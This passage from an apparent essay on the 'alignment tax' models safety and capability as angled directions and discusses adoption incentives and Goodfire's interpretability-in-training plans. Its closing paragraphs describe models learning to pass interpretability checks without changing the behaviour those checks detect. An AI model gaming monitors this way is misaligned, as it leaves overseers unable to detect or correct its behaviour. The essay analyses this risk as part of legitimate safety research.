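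The confusion probably comes from squaring the cosine, which removes its sign. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees therefore have the same tax rate, although capability rises at 60 degrees and falls at 120. The rate measures how closely safety and capability are linked, not whether the link is harmful. It does describe a real restriction at α = 0, where a developer can't make the model safer without changing its capability. That would be a problem for someone who wanted to avoid making models more capable.

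We can also use this picture to quantify the opportunity-cost objection. At 60 degrees, a step towards safety raises capability by 0.5B, but a step of the same size along c would have raised it by B. So the safety step has a negative tax compared with taking no step, but a positive tax compared with using the whole step for capability. Because cos α is never above 1, no safety step in this model can raise capability more than a step of the same size along c. A negative tax with total resources held equal must therefore come from something the model leaves out. For example, an auxiliary loss might help training reach a good solution that the main loss alone would have missed, as happened in many of the small networks that Milanesio and colleagues analysed.

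Real models have many capabilities, each with its own angle to the safety direction, so the same step can improve one and damage another. Young suggests measuring these angles before training to predict which capabilities will get worse. Young also distinguishes overlaps that come from the tasks themselves from accidental ones, which arise because a model has too few dimensions to keep every feature apart. Accidental overlaps shrink as models get wider. The cosine between two random directions typically has a size of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Young presents this as good news because it would reduce positive taxes, but accidental benefits would shrink too, so a small negative tax in a small model might disappear with scale.

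These predictions rely on a linear, local approximation, and the safety and capability directions may change over large steps. The analysis covers average rather than worst-case performance, and it assumes that the right safety direction is already known. The angle between the two directions may also be a poor guide to what happens in practice, as the experiments on gradient conflict found. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) treats this as an open question and measures the angle between two behaviours' directions separately from the effect that changing one behaviour has on the other.

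Transparency fits the picture less well than a behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests. How readable a layer is to a person depends on how the whole layer encodes information, which may not correspond to any single direction. Also, when an objective applies from the first training step, the two models being compared don't differ by just a small step from a shared starting point.

### Adoption and faster progress

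A negative tax would matter most for adoption. OpenAI argues that any positive tax may discourage developers from using safer methods, because they face pressure to deploy the most capable model. With a negative tax, the same pressure would favour the safer method. AE Studio's ideal was a technique that made advanced AI safe and improved capability so much that no serious competitor could do without it.

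Competition would reward the capability gain, though, not the transparency. In the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose the process-only reward, even though it produced far less valid reasoning than the mixture. Developers may adopt a transparency method and then adjust its weight, or drop parts of it, until it provides little transparency.

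Such methods could also speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) already includes *Let's Verify Step by Step* as an example, treating process supervision as a way to enhance a finished model. One critic of AE Studio's case argued that RLHF has made the overall problem worse by making AI more profitable, which encourages companies to build more of it. AE Studio replied that companies will pursue more capable AI anyway, so it is better for the gains to come from methods that also improve safety. This reply is more convincing when the capability gain would soon have happened without the method than when the method lets developers do something they otherwise couldn't.

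The company Goodfire faces this dilemma because it wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both the mathematics and the style. Goodfire hopes to keep the mathematics and discard the style by breaking each update into labelled features, and it expects this kind of control to let models learn from less data.

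The same essay acknowledges the concern that interpretability could help AI systems improve themselves and says that the company isn't trying to build a general superintelligence. But a method that lets models learn from less data would also be useful to developers who are trying to build one.

Using interpretability tools in training may also make them less reliable for checking the result, since a model can learn to pass a tool's checks without changing the behaviour the tool is meant to detect. Goodfire proposes using some tools for training and keeping others for testing, and reports early success with a detector that ran on a frozen copy of the model. It concedes that this separation has limits, because many tools share assumptions about how models represent information. If training exploited one of those assumptions, the tools kept for testing could fail too. Capability scores would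 still rise, so the developer would measure a negative tax even though the method no longer provided transparency.
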